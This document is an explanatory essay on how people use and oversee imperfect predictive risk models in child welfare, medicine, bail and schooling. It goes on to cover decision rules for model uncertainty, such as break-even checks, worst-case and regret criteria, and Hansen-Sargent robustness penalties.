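If a score matched their view, caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. If a score didn't match, caseworkers usually looked for reasons the model was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or to a parent's drinking, or that it couldn't know about recent events. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers changed their decision only twice, after scores of 16 and 20, and both times they became more cautious.

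The caseworkers may have been right to reject the advice. Even among children with a score of 20, only 35% were later removed from home, so a decision not to investigate could easily be correct. Caseworkers were also right that the model didn't take the new report into account. But they looked for flaws only in the scores they disagreed with. A team that takes the scores it agrees with as confirmation and dismisses the rest as model errors will become more confident whether or not it is right.

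Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the decisions to investigate, but this is weak evidence that the scores had no influence, because the margin of error is wide. The odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are more informative, though they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

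A larger trial found that a score did change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, little changed for those at lower risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Supervisors may have found the score more useful because they received it with the records, whereas people in Douglas County and in the MARS-ED hospital trial had already formed a view before they saw the score. Neither child-welfare study tested this explanation.

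### Misreading what the advice means

The Douglas County caseworkers may also have misunderstood the scale. A score of 12 out of 20 sounds like moderately high risk, but children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal. The screen showed the predicted removal rate for every score, yet caseworkers discussed only the score.

People may even misread a missing prediction. In the experiment on respiratory failure, withholding the suspect predictions brought the rate of unneeded treatment back to normal, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had ticked a box confirming that, when no prediction was shown, the model might or might not have identified the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Alternatively,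 the predictions they did see may have drawn their attention away from other causes.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfectly rational person can also draw the wrong conclusion from a forecast. In its example, a doctor's model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who received little treatment, intensive treatment might give this patient more time. If it learned from patients who had the most intensive treatment available, palliative care may be kinder. The right decision therefore depends on how those earlier patients were treated, which the forecast doesn't include.

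The doctor can also use the forecast to learn about the treatment. Suppose she expected treated patients like this one to live for 6 to 12 months and thought the model was trained on treated patients. A forecast of two months means at least one of these beliefs is wrong. Either some past patients went untreated, or the treatment works less well than she thought.

Nyberg and colleagues turn this into a simulation. A heavier patient has a worse outlook but receives a higher dose of chemotherapy. For a patient of weight W who receives dose A,

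survival in months = 12 − 0.1 × W + A,

plus a little random variation. In the past, doctors gave an average dose of W/8 + 2. A patient of average weight, 80, therefore received about 12 units and lived for about 16 months. A model learns from 1,000 such patients to predict survival from weight alone, so it predicts about 16 months for a new patient of that weight.

The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives 20 only if she expects the higher dose to add more than five months. It would really add ten. She knows how weight affects survival but is unsure how many months each unit of treatment adds. Call this number e. The forecast tells her that

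16 = 12 − 8 + e × (average past dose),

so e is 12 divided by whatever she believes the average past dose was. If she correctly believes it was 12, she concludes that each unit adds a month. If she is confident that it was 25, she concludes that each unit adds only 0.48 months, so ten more units would add 4.8 months, and she chooses the lower dose.

The equations give these approximate results for the average patient.

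| The doctor's mistake | Survival without the forecast | Survival with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| She thinks each unit adds 0.3 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| She thinks past patients averaged 25 units | 24 months | 14 months |

The forecast corrects a doctor's mistake about the treatment's effect, but the same accurate forecast can lead the doctor to undertreat if they are wrong about how past patients were treated. In this example, the forecast does harm only if the doctor believes that past patients received more than twice their real dose. A doctor who knows nothing about a model's training data could easily make an error that large.

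In the full simulations, the doctor was also somewhat uncertain about each quantity. Nyberg and colleagues made her average beliefs wrong one at a time and ran each setting 50 times, with new training data and a new patient each time. Wrong beliefs about past treatment could make the forecast harmful. Wrong beliefs about the random part of survival changed a decision only if they were extreme. Wrong beliefs about past patients' weights didn't matter if the prediction model had the right form, but with a misspecified model, even a moderate error could do harm. Adding as many as 32 patient characteristics made almost no difference.

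These results show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. The simulations used simple linear equations and invented data, and each doctor learned from a single forecast. Nyberg and colleagues accept that real doctors don't reason as their simulated doctor does. A real doctor might never ask how the developers chose the training patients, and might assume that a two-month forecast means treatment is pointless. Making her more rational wouldn't solve the problem. Better calibration wouldn't either, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast doesn't show the effect of treatment. Clear information about how past patients were treated would help with both her careless mistake and the simulated doctor's rational one.

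### Too much certainty in people and institutions

To weigh a model's advice properly, people need to know how reliable their own judgement is. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. People can overestimate their ability or performance, as the team leader in the earlier example did. They can wrongly believe that they are better than others. They can also be too sure that their beliefs are accurate, which Moore and Healy call overprecision. They report that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer to a factual question, the range typically contains it less than half the time.

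Overprecision can lead people to reject good advice. Suppose a caseworker thinks a child's risk is 20%, a model's estimate is 40%, and each estimate has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, she should settle on 30%. But if she believes her own typical error is only 5 points, the standard formula for combining estimates gives her view four times as much weight as the model's, and she settles on 24%. If the threshold for investigating is 25%, she will not investigate when she should. If instead she is realistic about her own error but the model's reported error is only 5 points, she will give the model too much weight and settle on 36%.

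Institutions also give exact predictions without any measure of uncertainty. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) criticises analysts who do this even though their predictions rest on weak assumptions. One of its examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010, the office predicted that the health-care reforms then before Congress would reduce the federal deficit by 138 billion dollars over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people and companies would respond to the law.

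Officials often want a single number. Manski recounts a story in which President Lyndon Johnson dismisses an economist's range of forecasts by saying that "ranges are for cattle". A single number makes it easier to compare proposals and harder for each side to pick the end of the range it prefers. But it hides how easily a decision based on it could be wrong, and everyone who relies on the number later may treat it as established fact.

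Printing a margin of error doesn't always solve this. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, the usual formula gives a 95% range of about 52% to 55% for the share of families who were ineligible. HMRC then changed how the scheme worked, and the share in the first rollout was 38%. Manski calls it "wishful extrapolation" when analysts assume without good reason that a finding from one setting will hold in another.

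### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who can receive public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

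Article 14 names the right problems, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It probably wouldn't apply to a rule like HMRC's even in an EU country, because the Act isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. HMRC did have people involved in the process, but most of the families whose payments they suspended in the first rollout were eligible.

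A reviewer can correct most of a system's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly overrides 10% of the correct decisions. She removes 60 errors and adds 90. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. The more accurate the system is, the higher this ratio must be.

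*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, examines a model that alerted hospital doctors to patients with a high risk of dying, so that the doctors could discuss the patients' wishes for care. Doctors disagreed with 15.7% of 1,830 alerts. Their agreement with an alert predicted death within 30 days about as well as raising the alert's threshold from 25% to 50%. Both methods had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57, which is close to guesswork.

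Even this result may overstate the doctors' accuracy. When they agreed with an alert, patients were more likely to have their resuscitation instructions changed. If some of those patients died because staff no longer tried to revive them, the deaths would make the doctors' agreement look more accurate than it was. But the doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who later died than the higher threshold did, which may matter more than overall accuracy when the action is a conversation.

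A child-abuse hotline provides better evidence for human oversight. After a technical fault made a tool there display some wrong risk scores, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Having other information about the families probably helped them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced staff were better at compensating for the errors, so an agency can't assume that senior reviewers will solve the problem.

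The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that agencies using AI to detect fraud should treat overreliance as a predictable design problem and test both the model's accuracy and how examiners use the tools.

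Being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is probably not enough by itself. The physicians in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours, and flawed advice still lowered their scores, although they might have done even worse without the training. Reviewers also need evidence that the system didn't use, such as the payroll records that cleared thousands of families in the HMRC case.

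## Is acting on an imperfect model worse than deciding without one?

If an agency switched off a model because reviewers often miss its errors, its staff would have to make every decision themselves, and they would make mistakes too. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. It's much less clear whether using formulas leaves people better off.

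### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do. A clinician can weigh test scores and background facts in his head, or somebody can put the same facts through a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

By the 1990s there were many more comparisons. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covered 136 studies and judged the formulas "almost invariably equal to or superior to" informal judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) estimated that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better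 in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to ties.

These studies compared ways of combining information, but somebody still has to collect it, and a formula can't use a fact that nobody has given it. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often, and then they lose its advantage.

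Most of the formulas were simple, so this evidence supports a points system worked out by hand at least as much as it supports machine learning. It is also only about accuracy. The risk score in the Maastricht emergency department predicted deaths better than the doctors did, but patients fared no better with it.

### The bail study

A team led by Jon Kleinberg (2018) tried to estimate what better predictions would achieve. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law, the judge is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. The team had records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, and tested it on cases not used in training.

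Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date and 62.7% were arrested again. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates.

The simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. Judges release 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss court. The simulation assumes that 20% of the other 40, or 8 people, would have missed court too. But judges may have jailed those 40 because of something they saw in the courtroom. If the true figure is 50%, releasing them would add 20 missed court dates instead of 8.

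Kleinberg's team reduced this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so both judges see similar people. The researchers can let the algorithm choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can count the missed court dates among the remaining 80 and compare the total with the strict judge's. On this test, the algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing 48.2% as many extra people as they did. If it jailed as many as they did, the reduction would be 75.8% larger.

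That is strong evidence that judges rank defendants badly, because it doesn't depend on guesses about jailed people. But it covers only decisions to be stricter than the lenient judges. The estimate that the city could jail 41.9% fewer people involves releasing defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed, so it still depends on such guesses.

Judges might also have had other goals, such as preventing violence. The team found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. The study's largest limitation is that no judge used the algorithm. The caseworkers in Douglas County rarely changed a decision after seeing a score, and judges might do the same. Detention before trial fell sharply after New Jersey introduced a risk assessment in 2017, but Liu and colleagues caution that it's hard to separate the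 effects of such tools from those of wider reforms.

### Doing nothing also relies on a prediction

An agency that never acts is behaving as if every case's probability were below the threshold for acting. That assumption may be right, but it is also a model, and usually nobody has tested it.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 families have a 40% risk of a crisis and the other 900 have a 5% risk. A visit is worth 400 if it prevents a crisis and −100 if the family didn't need it, so the threshold for visiting is a 20% risk. The agency can make up to 150 visits.

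| How the agency chooses | High-risk families visited | Low-risk families visited | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of each family's risk | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| A crude model | 80 | 70 | 2,750 |
| Nobody gets a visit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff judgement | 60 | 90 | −750 |

The crude model wastes about 114 of its 150 visits and achieves little more than a quarter of what perfect knowledge would. But perfect knowledge isn't available, so the agency should use the crude model if these are its only options. If the staff were better at choosing, it should rely on them instead.

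Without a predictive model, an organisation would often follow rules, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang. Housing agencies, for example, give priority to certain categories of applicants. Johnson and Zhang found that these categories reflected a loose mix of aims, such as meeting health needs, favouring local people and rewarding the "deserving poor". Even a quite inaccurate model can be better than such rules, but replacing them can also mean losing an aim that people cared about.

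### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that predictive optimization should count as illegitimate unless developers can show otherwise. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. This definition excludes PredPol, which sends police to places, and hand-written rules like those behind HMRC's child benefit suspensions and Robodebt.

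They searched 387 news articles, papers and other documents, found 47 applications and chose eight with serious consequences for people.

| System | What it predicts | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or a missed court date | Release or bail before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Interviews and hiring |
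| EAB Navigate | Whether a student stays or graduates | Offers of help |
| Upstart | Loan repayment or future salary | Loans and interest rates |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | High risk of suicide | Welfare checks |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Places in a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Life insurance and its price |

They make seven criticisms of these systems:

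- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show what would help.
- The model predicts a stand-in for what matters. Optum's tool uses healthcare costs to represent healthcare needs, although people with poor access to care cost less.
- The training data come from a different population. In some places that use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
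- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A simple model with two variables did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this.
- Giving people a real chance to challenge a decision takes staff time, which uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by filling a CV with keywords from the job advert.

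The criticism about unequal errors rests on a mathematical result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score puts defendants at either 10% or 50% risk of reoffending, and the court detains those at 50%. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 are at the higher risk. Half of those 500 wouldn't reoffend, so the court needlessly detains 250 of the group's 700 non-reoffenders, or 36%. In another group of 1,000, only 200 are at the higher risk, and the court needlessly detains 100 of 820 non-reoffenders, or 12%. The score is equally accurate for both groups at each risk level, yet a person who wouldn't reoffend is nearly three times as likely to be detained in the first group.

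Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every criticism in every application. They want developers to carry the burden of proof. Their rubric of 27 questions, with two to five on each criticism, can be used by campaigners to challenge a system or by developers to check their own. A blog post about the work, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, concludes that these applications "overwhelmingly fail to work as promised".

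That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the February 2023 draft, 34 of the 56 combinations of system and criticism had only partial or circumstantial support. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research, but the size of many of the problems remains unknown. More importantly, the analysis didn't measure whether people fared worse than under the previous practice. Judges and hiring managers also make unequal errors, learn from unrepresentative cases and reach decisions that are hard to challenge.

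Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They propose several alternatives, including priority by category and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, older people had priority over younger ones, and health workers were near the front of the queue, partly as a reward for the risks they had taken. People could understand these rules, argue about them and work out when their turn would come. An algorithm that ranked everyone by their risk of death might have saved more lives per dose, but it would have made all three much harder.

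But replacing a predictive model with a simple rule isn't automatically safer, as Robodebt showed.

### How predictable are people's lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well life outcomes can be predicted. Researchers had followed thousands of American children from birth and collected almost 13,000 variables about each family by the time the child was nine. The organisers invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. They kept some of the outcomes secret so they could score the entries. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and the results appeared in 2020.

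The organisers scored each entry with

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from guessing the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller. A benchmark model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners.

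The teams had complete data on only about 2,000 families, so more data might have helped. Later interviews with 40 of the families pointed to deeper limits, such as important events after the last survey and facts the surveys had never covered. However, a Danish model called life2vec, published in 2023, was trained on the records of millions of people and predicted early deaths better than other methods. This suggests larger datasets help with some outcomes, but deaths may be easier to predict than evictions or grades.

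*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that Wisconsin's school dropout warnings sorted students accurately, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated from high school on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. These results also seem at first to contradict the Challenge.

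But these figures correspond to an R² of only about 0.12 for the three labels, which is within the range of the best entries in the Challenge. A model can be good at identifying groups with different risks but still poor at predicting individual outcomes. For example, most students whom Wisconsin labelled high-risk graduated on time.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin launched its system in 2012. Each year it used more than 40 facts about students and their schools to estimate every middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. The state recommended that schools help the high-risk students first, about 11% of each year group, but it let the schools decide what help to give.

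To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. These students had almost identical scores, so any difference in their graduation rates was probably due to the label. Among the 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

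This is weak evidence that the system helped, and it isn't good evidence that the system failed. With about 65,000 students in each year group, an effect of 4.8 points on everyone labelled high-risk would mean about 340 more graduates a year, with a range from about 140 fewer to 830 more. The comparison also can't show how the system affected students far from the cut-off, or whether Wisconsin would have done better without any labels.

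Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students to whom the first model gave the lowest scores, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the equivalent group from the second model. They argue that both groups would benefit equally from extra help, so the simpler method would work just as well.

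Whether that is right depends on how the help works, which nobody has measured. In a year group of 65,000, each method would select about 7,150 students. If help raises every selected student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, both methods produce about 360 more graduates. If help instead works for one in eight of the selected students who would otherwise not graduate on time, the full model produces about 350 more and the simpler one about 285. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the simpler method might even do better, because the students it selects have higher test scores and better attendance and so may need only a little help.

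The simpler method would overlook struggling students at good schools, but it would direct attention to things that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way" to improve graduation. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City.

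The labels also did harm that graduation rates don't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student objected that listing children as high-risk amounted to "already labeling them" instead of giving them a chance. The scores were also unequal across racial groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 35% and other students around 60%, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped the White students before the others.

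The Wisconsin evidence doesn't fully support either side. The critics are right that accurate sorting didn't lead to a clear benefit, and that much simpler information was nearly as good. However, Liu and colleagues report that in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That programme had advisers whose job was to act on the data, while Wisconsin mostly supplied a label. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the data contributed.

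### Facts and the cost of errors

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could check, such as whether a score beats the judges, rules or lotteries it would replace, and whether help works best for the students at highest risk. The evidence favours formulas over unaided experts on accuracy but is mixed on outcomes, and the answer probably differs from one system to the next.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. In 2015, Kleinberg and co-authors proposed using predicted deaths to reallocate hip and knee replacements, since a patient who dies within a year gets little from the operation. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues doubt that it's acceptable to be wrong about nearly four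 people for each one the model gets right.

That ratio leaves out the roughly 49,000 healthier patients who would get the operations instead. If the number of operations is fixed, someone has to wait under any policy. The objection still has some force, because a patient who loses her place because of a prediction may have a stronger complaint than one who never reached the front of the queue. More data can't settle how much weight that complaint deserves.

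People also notice some errors more than others. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* (2025) points out that a judge who wrongly releases someone may find out, but nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have come back to court. This may make judges harsher. Any presumption against predictive systems has a similar problem, since nobody can identify the people an unused system would have helped.

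Wang and colleagues would demand more justification for systems that have severe consequences, impose burdens or can't be avoided. A score used to help decide whom to jail should need strong evidence that it improves on judges' decisions, while one used to offer free tutoring needs less, though still some, because the money could have paid for something else. Both should also be compared with options that don't require a prediction. For example, Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances.

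### Many people's errors and one model's errors

Human errors vary from person to person and over time. Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, describes research showing that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge is inconsistent from day to day. This is unfair, since a defendant's freedom can depend on which judge is working. But it also means that someone who suffers one bad decision may well get a better one next time.

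When every employer uses the same model, an applicant wrongly rejected by one has no second chance with the others. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers. If each employer independently rejects 20% of them by mistake, there are 1,000 wrongful rejections, but each person has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of being rejected by all five. If all five employers instead use one model that wrongly rejects 15%, the number of wrongful rejections falls to 750, but the same 150 people are rejected everywhere. The shared model makes fewer mistakes but harms those 150 people more, and they may never find out why they can't get a job.

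The difference is smaller if the employers share a prejudice, because their errors then fall on the same people even without a model. Judges' errors aren't purely random either, since the bail study found patterns in them that an algorithm could learn.

An error in a model used for many decisions can do more damage before anyone stops it, but it is also easier to correct than the separate mistakes of hundreds of judges, because one fix can apply to many cases. HMRC, for example, used one payroll check to restore thousands of families' payments.

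Inconsistency between people also helps researchers evaluate decisions. Kleinberg's team could check the algorithm against the judges only because some judges released defendants whom others would have jailed. If one model with one risk cut-off had decided every case, everyone above the cut-off would have been jailed, and the records would not show how many of them would have returned to court.

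## How should one decide when every available model may be wrong?

People who rely on a model have to allow for mistakes that may never show up in the records. They can start by working out how wrong the model would have to be for a different choice to be better.

### The break-even check

In a hypothetical choice, option A usually gains 10 but sometimes loses 100, while option B always gains 2. If a model's estimate of a 5% chance of loss is correct, A is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, more than twice as much as B.

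If the real chance of the loss is p, A is worth 10 − 110p. This falls below 2 once p is above 8/110, or about 7.3%, so the decision-maker only needs to know whether p might be higher than that. If the model's 5% comes from 5 losses in 100 past cases, the usual 95% range runs from about 2% to 11%, so p could easily be above 7.3%. If it comes from 50 losses in 1,000 cases, the range is 3.7% to 6.5%, and random error alone probably wouldn't change the choice.

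The same check works for other assumptions. With the chance of loss at 5%, A remains better until the loss exceeds 150. If the model left out a disaster with a loss of 1,000, a chance of about 1 in 400 would be enough to make B better. People may be unable to estimate that chance precisely, but they can often say whether 1 in 400 seems absurdly high or quite possible.

A calculation with dozens of uncertain numbers has no single break-even point. For such calculations, Watson and Holmes measure how far the whole model would have to move, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, before another action became best. In the invented choice, moving from 5% to 7.3% is a small divergence, about 0.005. If the true chance were 7.3%, 100 cases would typically favour it over 5% by odds of only 1.6 to 1, but 1,000 cases would favour it by about 120 to 1.

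Watson and Holmes tried this on a fictitious decision about whether a health service should fund a vaccine. In their 28-parameter model, the expected cost is slightly lower without the vaccine, but costs vary more. A tiny shift of the model in the most damaging direction makes the vaccine the better choice. When they shifted the model at random, going without the vaccine remained at least as likely to be the best choice. The decision not to fund the vaccine is therefore fragile if the model errs in the worst possible direction, but fairly safe if its errors have no particular direction. A health service that knew its model left out rare complications would have reason to worry about the damaging direction.

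An illustrative model of breast cancer screening recommended screening once every 15 months from age 59, but a small shift in the model made 55 the better starting age. Most of the expected loss came from about 10% of the outcomes, so a slight error in their probability could change the recommendation.

### The worst case over several models

When a choice fails the break-even check, the decision-maker needs another rule, and the standard theory of rational choice doesn't offer one. Someone who follows the axioms that Leonard Savage published in 1954 has one set of probabilities and picks the option with the best average result. The economists Hansen and Sargent point out that the theory therefore leaves out the decision-maker's fear that the model is wrong.

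One approach is to list several plausible models, find each option's value under the model least favourable to it, and choose the option whose worst-case value is highest. Another is to choose the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest, where regret is how much less an option is worth under a model than the best option under that model.

| Chance of the loss | Value of A | Value of B | Regret from choosing A | Regret from choosing B |
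|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 2 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A's worst value is −1 and B's is 2, so someone who plans for the worst case chooses B. But A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 5.8, so someone who wants to limit regret chooses A. The choices differ because the worst-case rule doesn't count the value lost by choosing B if the optimistic model is right.

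The results of both rules depend heavily on which models are on the list. If the most pessimistic model's estimate were 7% instead of 10%, A's worst value would be 2.3 and the worst-case rule would also lead to A. The regret rule would lead to B only if that estimate were above about 12.5%.

Minimising the largest regret can also make the choice depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose somebody adds a bet that gains 143 if A's loss would have occurred and costs 7 otherwise. It is worth −4, 0.5 and 8 under the three models. The largest regrets are now 9 for A, 6 for B and 11.8 for the bet. The decision-maker therefore switches from A to B because of an option that she rejects. Whoever draws up the list of proposals could influence the result this way.

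Somebody also has to decide which models to include in the list. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, note that the worst-case rule alone doesn't determine how the list should change with new information. They propose deriving the list from the decision-maker's Bayesian beliefs about the models, so that it shrinks as evidence accumulates. But if none of the candidates is true, the list will shrink around the best-fitting wrong model. Van Oosten and Wang handle that case with a separate adjustment.

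### Putting a price on pessimism

Hansen and Sargent's adjustment, which they developed from engineers' methods for controlling unstable systems, starts from a single model. Imagine an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to make an option look as bad as possible, but has to pay for every change. Small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive. If q stands for the model's probabilities, p for the opponent's altered ones and u for the payoff, the option's value is

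the lowest possible value of E_p[u] + λ × D(p‖q).

E_p is the average under the altered probabilities, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ is the price of each unit of divergence. The opponent's best move has a simple form, which reduces the whole calculation to

−λ ln E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

When λ is 50, the average inside the logarithm for A is 0.95 × exp(−0.2) + 0.05 × exp(2), or about 1.147. A is therefore worth −50 × ln 1.147, or about −6.9. B is worth 2 for any λ, because the opponent can't change a guaranteed payoff by altering probabilities.

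| λ | Chance of the loss after the opponent's changes | Value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5% | 4.5 | A |
| 500 | 6.2% | 3.9 | A |
| 145 | 10% | 2.0 | Either |
| 50 | 32% | −6.9 | B |

At λ = 50, A's average payoff with a 32% chance of loss is about −25, and the penalty on the opponent's changes adds about 19. As λ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and A's value falls towards −100, its worst outcome.

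λ has the same units as the payoffs. An office that used 500 with payoffs in pounds would have to use 50,000 with payoffs in pence to get the same decisions. When λ is large, the value is close to the average payoff minus the variance divided by 2λ. A's variance is about 575, so this gives 4.5 − 575/1,000 = 3.9 at λ = 500. Options with rare, large losses have a high variance, so the adjustment counts against them most.

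### Doubting one model and doubting them all

A government using ten climate models may wonder which is right and also suspect that all ten share a mistake. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) combines the worst-case rule with the penalty to deal with both doubts. It builds on Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020), which distinguishes between structured and unstructured models. Structured models are those proposed for scientific or practical reasons. Unstructured models are alternative sets of probabilities that nobody believes in, used only to test a decision. In Orlando's *When Models Are Wrong*, Cerreia-Vioglio compares unstructured models to a safety belt.

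If Q is the list of structured models, an option f has the value

V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

The function c measures the distance between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are the same. The opponent can therefore use any listed model without penalty, but using any other model incurs a penalty that depends on its distance from the nearest listed one. If c is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the calculation amounts to applying Hansen and Sargent's formula to each listed model and taking the lowest result.

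Suppose that, under the listed models, the chance of A's loss is 2%, 5% and 6%. A has the following values, compared with 2 for B.

| | Only the 5% model | All three models |
|---|---|---|
| No fear that every listed model is wrong (λ infinite) | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Some fear (λ = 200) | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Someone chooses A if they are unsure which model is right but trust that one of them is, or if they have only the 5% model and aren't sure it's right. Someone with both doubts chooses B, even though A has the higher average payoff under every model on the list.

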